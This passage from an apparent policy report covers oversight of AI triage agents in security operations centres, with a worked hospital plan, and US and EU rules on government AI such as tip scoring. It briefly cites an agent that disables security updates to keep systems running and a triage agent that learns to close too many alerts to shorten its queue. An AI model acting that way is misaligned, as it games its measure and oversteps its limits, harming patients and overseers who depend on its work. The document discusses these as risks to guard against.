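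A drill also tests how the team would cope with the extra work when the agent fails. If the agent normally closes 98% of alerts, people can't take over all its work. They need a list of which alerts to read first and have to accept that others will wait.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving agents more independence in stages, and reducing it after failures. The NCSC suggests starting during office hours, when more people can watch, and extending the agent's work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This delays automation when it would help most, since those are the hours when fewer people are available to contain an attack. Until then, a SOC could use simple, well-tested isolation rules at night and limit the agent to making recommendations.

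Staff should write the conditions for any change before they see the results, or an enthusiastic manager can find a reason to continue. They also need to choose the measures carefully. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates because its goal is to keep a system running. Similarly, a triage agent judged by the length of its queue could learn to close too many alerts. An agent should return to an earlier stage after it gets a new model or a major change to its instructions, because successful tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

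After an incident in which an AI agent behaved unexpectedly, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued guidance in August recommending that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. A SOC can't do this for thousands of closures a day, so it has to reserve approval for the actions that matter most and review a sample of the rest.

### A plan for a hospital

Suppose a hospital group receives 3,000 alerts a day, about three of them real, and uses an agent with AIDA's error rates. Two analysts work each of the three daily shifts. Each has six working hours, which gives a total of 36 hours a day, enough for 216 ten-minute reviews. The figures and rules in this example are invented, and any hospital would have to adjust them to its own systems.

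| Work | Reviews of ten minutes a day | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that the agent escalates | 40 | 6⅔ |
| Closed alerts about clinical systems and administrators, using the decide-first procedure | 60 | 10 |
| Other closed alerts, chosen at random | 20 | 3⅓ |
| Longer investigations | 60 | 10 |
| Reserve for busy periods | 36 | 6 |

Even if a year's 7,300 random checks find no errors, the agent could still have missed about 440 alerts that year. The hospital therefore also plants 300 attack alerts a year, 60 for each of five kinds of attack. If the agent escalates all of them and they resemble real attacks, it probably misses fewer than 1% of the 1,100 or so real alerts a year, or at most about 11.

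The hospital decides what the agent may do based on how each action could affect patients. It uses the threshold for acting without a person only where it can reasonably estimate how much harm a mistake would cause.

| Action | Who decides | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Close a routine alert | The agent, with later sampling | Reopen the alert |
| Isolate an office laptop after a rarely false alert, such as password copying | The software at once, up to ten laptops an hour | A technician reconnects it within 30 minutes |
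| Disable a clinician's account | An analyst, after checking that the clinician has another way to open patient records | The service desk restores access |
| Cut a medication server's internet connection | The software at once, because wards can manage without it for an hour | The duty analyst restores it |
| Disconnect a medication server completely | The SOC's duty lead and the clinical duty manager together | Engineers follow a tested restart plan |
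| Delete logs or change the agent's own permissions | Never the agent | Staff restore a protected copy |

The head of the SOC is responsible for the agent, and the duty lead on each shift can stop it without asking anyone. If the duty lead doesn't answer within five minutes, the system calls a named deputy. The agent only makes recommendations for its first two months. After that, it can isolate laptops during the day if it has recommended fewer than five mistaken isolations a week and caught every password theft staged as a test. After another two months, it can also isolate them at night.

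The hospital withdraws these powers if the agent misses a planted attack on a clinical system, isolates a clinical device, or, for two days in a row, creates more work than the analysts can review. Every three months, the team works a shift without the agent. About 1,000 alerts arrive during the shift and two analysts can review only 72, so they practise choosing the most urgent.

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a program starts copying passwords on a hospital's reception laptop. The AI agent isolates the laptop and calls the duty analyst. Four minutes later, someone signs in to the medication server with an administrator's account. The agent cuts the server's internet connection but keeps the server available to the wards. The analyst checks the server's own records without seeing the agent's verdict and finds a program that nobody recognises. The duty lead calls the clinical duty manager, and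 nurses print the current medication charts before engineers fully disconnect the server.

If the records had instead shown a supplier's planned maintenance, the analyst would have restored the connection within minutes. The next morning, the head of the SOC goes through the log with the clinical manager to check how long each step took. If printing the charts took 25 minutes and the plan allowed ten, the hospital has to find a faster way, such as printing a fresh set at the start of every night shift.

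## Which laws and rules govern these systems?

American and European rules impose most of their requirements on government software that affects people's rights or safety. They impose far fewer on software that protects computer networks, and both exempt national security. A federal agency that uses AI to rank tips may have to test the software and review its effects on the public, while a company whose AI agent closes security alerts faces almost no rules written for AI. Compliance is poor in the United States. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, missed an April 2026 deadline to put safeguards on its riskiest AI, and by late August it had published no update.

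### The American safeguards

The main federal rules are in a memorandum known as M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It covers federal agencies' own use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil liberties, privacy or safety. This can be so even if a person makes the final decision. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

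- test the AI before deploying it;
- assess its likely effects, have a colleague who did not help develop it review the assessment, and have an official sign for the risk;
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer the people affected a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
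- let users and the public comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work, and small, short pilots are exempt. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system can't sue under it.

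The appeal safeguard works better for benefit claims than for tips. Someone who loses a benefit usually hears about it, but a caller rarely learns that software gave their warning a low score, and the subject of a tip may not know the tip exists.

Under the oversight safeguard, agencies don't have to require human approval for a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, but they still have to decide who oversees it and who is accountable. A federal SOC could therefore let software isolate a laptop immediately.

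### What counts as a "principal basis"

The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for their actions. In law enforcement, these include risk assessments of individuals, identification of suspects, crime forecasts and social media monitoring. An official can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, but must record the decision in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

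DHS has used this exception often. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact and 46 that it presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. DHS usually reasoned that the AI only supported a decision. One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that the tool only outputs addresses, but a wrong address could do serious harm by sending officers to the wrong home.

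Agencies across the government removed 110 uses from the high-impact category in this way, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, said it can be hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision and easier to tell whether it plays any part. A test of whether AI plays any part would also cover many trivial uses, however, such as a spelling checker in a case report. An agency could avoid that by dropping only the word "principal" and keeping the requirement of a significant effect.

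DHS lists ICE's tip-processing tool simply as "not high-impact", which suggests that it did not think the tool fell into any of the categories presumed to be high-impact. The tool arguably falls into one of them, translation that directly informs an agency's decision, because analysts read its English summary of a foreign-language tip first. DHS could reply that analysts can translate the full tip before they act, but that defence is fair only if they usually do so.

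Press accounts of the Justice Department's 2025 inventory don't mention the FBI's tip scoring, so it is unclear how the department classifies it. The FBI could argue that an examiner's judgement is the principal basis for each decision. This is plausible for phone calls if a person reads every synopsis, but not for social media posts if the score alone still determines which ones anyone reviews. The budget office's list of AI risks includes cases where an application "silently declines to take an action". On balance, at least the screening of posts should count as high-impact.

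### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop found that, in January 2026, none of the FBI's nine deployed high-impact AI uses had completed the required steps, and all but one relied on systems from unnamed vendors. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the impact assessments were unfinished and that work on fail-safes and monitoring was under way. The Justice Department as a whole listed 114 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*.

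Agencies handled the AI risk management deadline differently. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied, and filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also withdrew four others. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which removed the duty to apply the safeguards. The change may well have been correct, since both were general-purpose Microsoft assistants. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security published no update.

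In August, FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had missed the deadline and still had not posted a new inventory. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the FBI has finished the safeguards for its nine uses, waived them, stopped the uses or carried on without them. The bureau's chief AI officer said some tools had gone "back to the drawing board" after internal review, but did not name them. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the current administration's minimal transparency standards.

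The government-wide record is also incomplete. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the budget office's data, found 445 high-impact uses. For each safeguard, agencies had left about 71% of the entries blank. They reported an established appeal process for only 16 uses. A blank does not prove that an agency did nothing, and some of these systems are not yet in operation. Veterans Affairs, for example, accounts for 215 of the 445 uses but had deployed only 90 of them by April.

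Inventories can also omit whole systems. In February 2025, DHS's inspector general found that the department had initially left out 66 AI uses, including ICE's facial recognition, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

### Who falls outside the memorandum

The safeguards don't apply to members of the US intelligence community or to national security systems, such as computers that handle intelligence work. The law that the memorandum relies on includes only the FBI's "intelligence elements" in that community, and the Justice Department evidently accepts that some FBI uses are high-impact. However, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that FBI officials told the office the entire bureau belongs to the intelligence community, which would exempt it from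 the safeguards altogether. The boundary is harder to draw for a tip line that receives reports about both ordinary crime and terrorism.

The exemption has a clearer effect on fusion centres. DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which posts officers to the centres, is part of the intelligence community, so it doesn't have to apply the safeguards or list its AI uses. The memorandum also doesn't bind the states and cities that run the centres.

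An older federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, does apply to many centres. It governs shared criminal-intelligence databases that receive certain federal grants, and fusion centres commonly adopt it as their standard. A centre may store information about a person in such a database only if it reasonably suspects that the person is involved in crime and the information is relevant to that crime. It may not record political, religious or social views unless they relate directly to the suspected crime. Staff may share a record only with people who need it for their work and are entitled to see it. They must delete the record after five years unless they confirm that it still meets the conditions for storage.

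Most tips don't amount to reasonable suspicion when they arrive, so centres normally keep them in separate files under looser rules. Tip-scoring software mostly works on those files. A high score shouldn't move someone into the intelligence database, because reasonable suspicion requires facts about that person and the score only predicts how useful an examiner will find the tip. The regulation predates modern machine learning and doesn't address whether an agency must retrain a model after deleting a record used to train it.

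### What auditors have found

In a December 2024 audit, the Justice Department's inspector general examined whether the FBI was following a 2022 law on intelligence agencies' use of AI. The audit did not measure the accuracy of particular tools. The inspector general credited the FBI with useful first steps, such as an ethics council that has reviewed proposed uses since 2021 and approves or rejects them by majority vote. But the FBI had not finished assessing its need for AI, and its report to Congress was more than a year late.

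Most importantly for oversight, FBI staff said they usually can't tell whether bought software contains AI unless the vendor supplies a full list of components, which few do. Staff could therefore use AI without knowing it, and without the ethics council having reviewed it. Vendors also don't have to allow independent testing of their models' accuracy.

Congress's audit office, GAO, has found weak management at the intelligence office that works with fusion centres. *Homeland Security* (2025) reports that DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis had not consistently carried out required oversight of the department's intelligence work since 2013. The office first reported the results of its programme reviews for the 2024 fiscal year. It also lacked a process for finding experts to check draft reports, and analysts said this had caused errors. DHS accepted all seven recommendations, and the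 office completed a list of expert reviewers in June 2025. The audit was not about AI, but an office that struggles to find reviewers for reports written by people will probably also struggle to check AI summaries.

Two bodies that could have examined the effects on the public lost much of their capacity in 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and can see classified material. In January, the president removed three of its members, leaving it without a quorum. In March, DHS moved to cut nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints about the department. Both decisions led to lawsuits.

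### The European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies as well as governments, and its heaviest duties cover a list of "high-risk" uses. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties match much of the advice in the previous section but, like the Five Eyes guidance, the Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee.

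The list's law-enforcement category includes software that assesses the reliability of evidence, a person's risk of offending, or a person's risk of becoming a victim. A separate category covers software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police. A police tip scorer could fall under either, depending on what it scores and how police use the score. A developer can avoid the high-risk duties by showing that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions. That exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Software can "materially influence" a decision without being its "principal basis", which is the American test, so the European rules would probably cover more tip-ranking software.

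The Act regulates network defence much more lightly. Its high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, but its introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A SOC agent that sorts alerts for an electricity company would therefore normally be exempt from the high-risk duties. A system such as Facade, which scores employees' behaviour, is harder to classify because the list also covers software that monitors and evaluates workers.

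The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. If a police force later uses such a system for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

Under the Act as adopted, the duties on listed high-risk uses start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they change the design significantly. So even without a postponement, a police force could lawfully use an existing tip scorer for years before the high-risk duties applied.

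A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, governs cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, health and transport. The organisations it covers must have procedures for handling incidents. When they learn of a significant incident, they must send an early warning to the national authorities within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Senior managers must approve and oversee their organisation's security measures.

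NIS2 doesn't regulate triage agents specifically, but if one wrongly closes an alert, it could delay a report. The 24-hour reporting period starts when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, and the organisation may be unaware if only software has processed the evidence. It couldn't safely rely on being unaware, because regulators could still ask whether its procedures for detecting and handling incidents were adequate.

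### Three systems compared

The table shows how these rules apply to an agent that closes alerts for a company, a system that scores tips for the police, and an agent that defends military networks for a government.

| System | United States | European Union | Who can inspect it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's alert-closing agent | M-25-21 does not apply | Normally not high-risk, but NIS2 applies in covered sectors | In the EU, cybersecurity authorities in those sectors; in the US, mainly regulators of particular industries |
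| Police tip scorer | M-25-21 applies to a federal agency if the score is a principal basis for decisions; 28 CFR Part 23 limits many shared databases | Probably high-risk if it assesses people or evidence, or ranks emergency calls | In the EU, normally the data-protection authority; in the US, inspectors general and Congress for federal systems, and state or local auditors for others |
| Military network-defence agent | Outside M-25-21 | Outside the AI Act | Only bodies with access to secret material, such as legislative committees |

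The company's agent may be the least supervised of the three. An American firm outside a regulated industry can let software close every alert, and no public body has a routine right to check what it missed. This lack of oversight is easier to defend than secrecy about tips, because a missed intrusion often hurts the company itself. But customers can lose their data too, and they have no way to compare how often firms miss intrusions.

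The military agent can do more damage, and the policies that replace M-25-21 leave a gap. The budget office refers agencies to, among other policies, a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, whose 2023 version excludes autonomous systems in cyberspace. Other military and intelligence rules still apply, but the public can see little of how officials follow them.

A government AI agent that defends civilian networks is harder to classify. In the United States, M-25-21 could apply if a civilian agency ran the agent on ordinary government computers. In the EU, the rules that apply would depend on whether the agent's purpose was exclusively national security. A government planning something like Britain's Cyber Shield should settle which rules apply before the agent starts work on hospitals' and companies' systems.

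### Secrecy and accountability

Agencies have a good reason to keep some details secret. If the FBI published the phrases that lower a tip's score, someone could word a real threat to score low and send hundreds of alarming fakes that would rank above it. An intruder who knew a SOC's isolation rules could avoid triggering them. The Department of Justice says it followed the standard for freedom-of-information requests when it withheld sensitive details from its 2024 inventory, and preferred to release part of an entry rather than none of it.

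The case for disclosure is that secrecy also hides mistakes. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, told FedScoop that outsiders have no real insight into the quality of the FBI's AI. Outsiders also cannot easily learn that a system exists. For example, the FBI's privacy assessment of its tip database left out the scoring software.

The secrecy argument doesn't justify withholding everything. The FBI could keep its threshold and model details secret but publish how many posts nobody read, how long low-scoring tips waited, and how many urgent tips examiners found in a random sample of them. An attacker would learn that the system makes mistakes, but not how to cause one. The EU's AI Act makes a similar compromise by listing police systems in a part of its register that regulators can read but the public can't.

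Inspectors with security clearance could check the rest. They can find what an agency fails to disclose, as they did with the 66 uses missing from DHS's inventory. But they can't easily test a model if the vendor won't give even its customer access to it. An agency buying tip-ranking software should therefore insist that the contract give inspectors access, while it can still choose another vendor.
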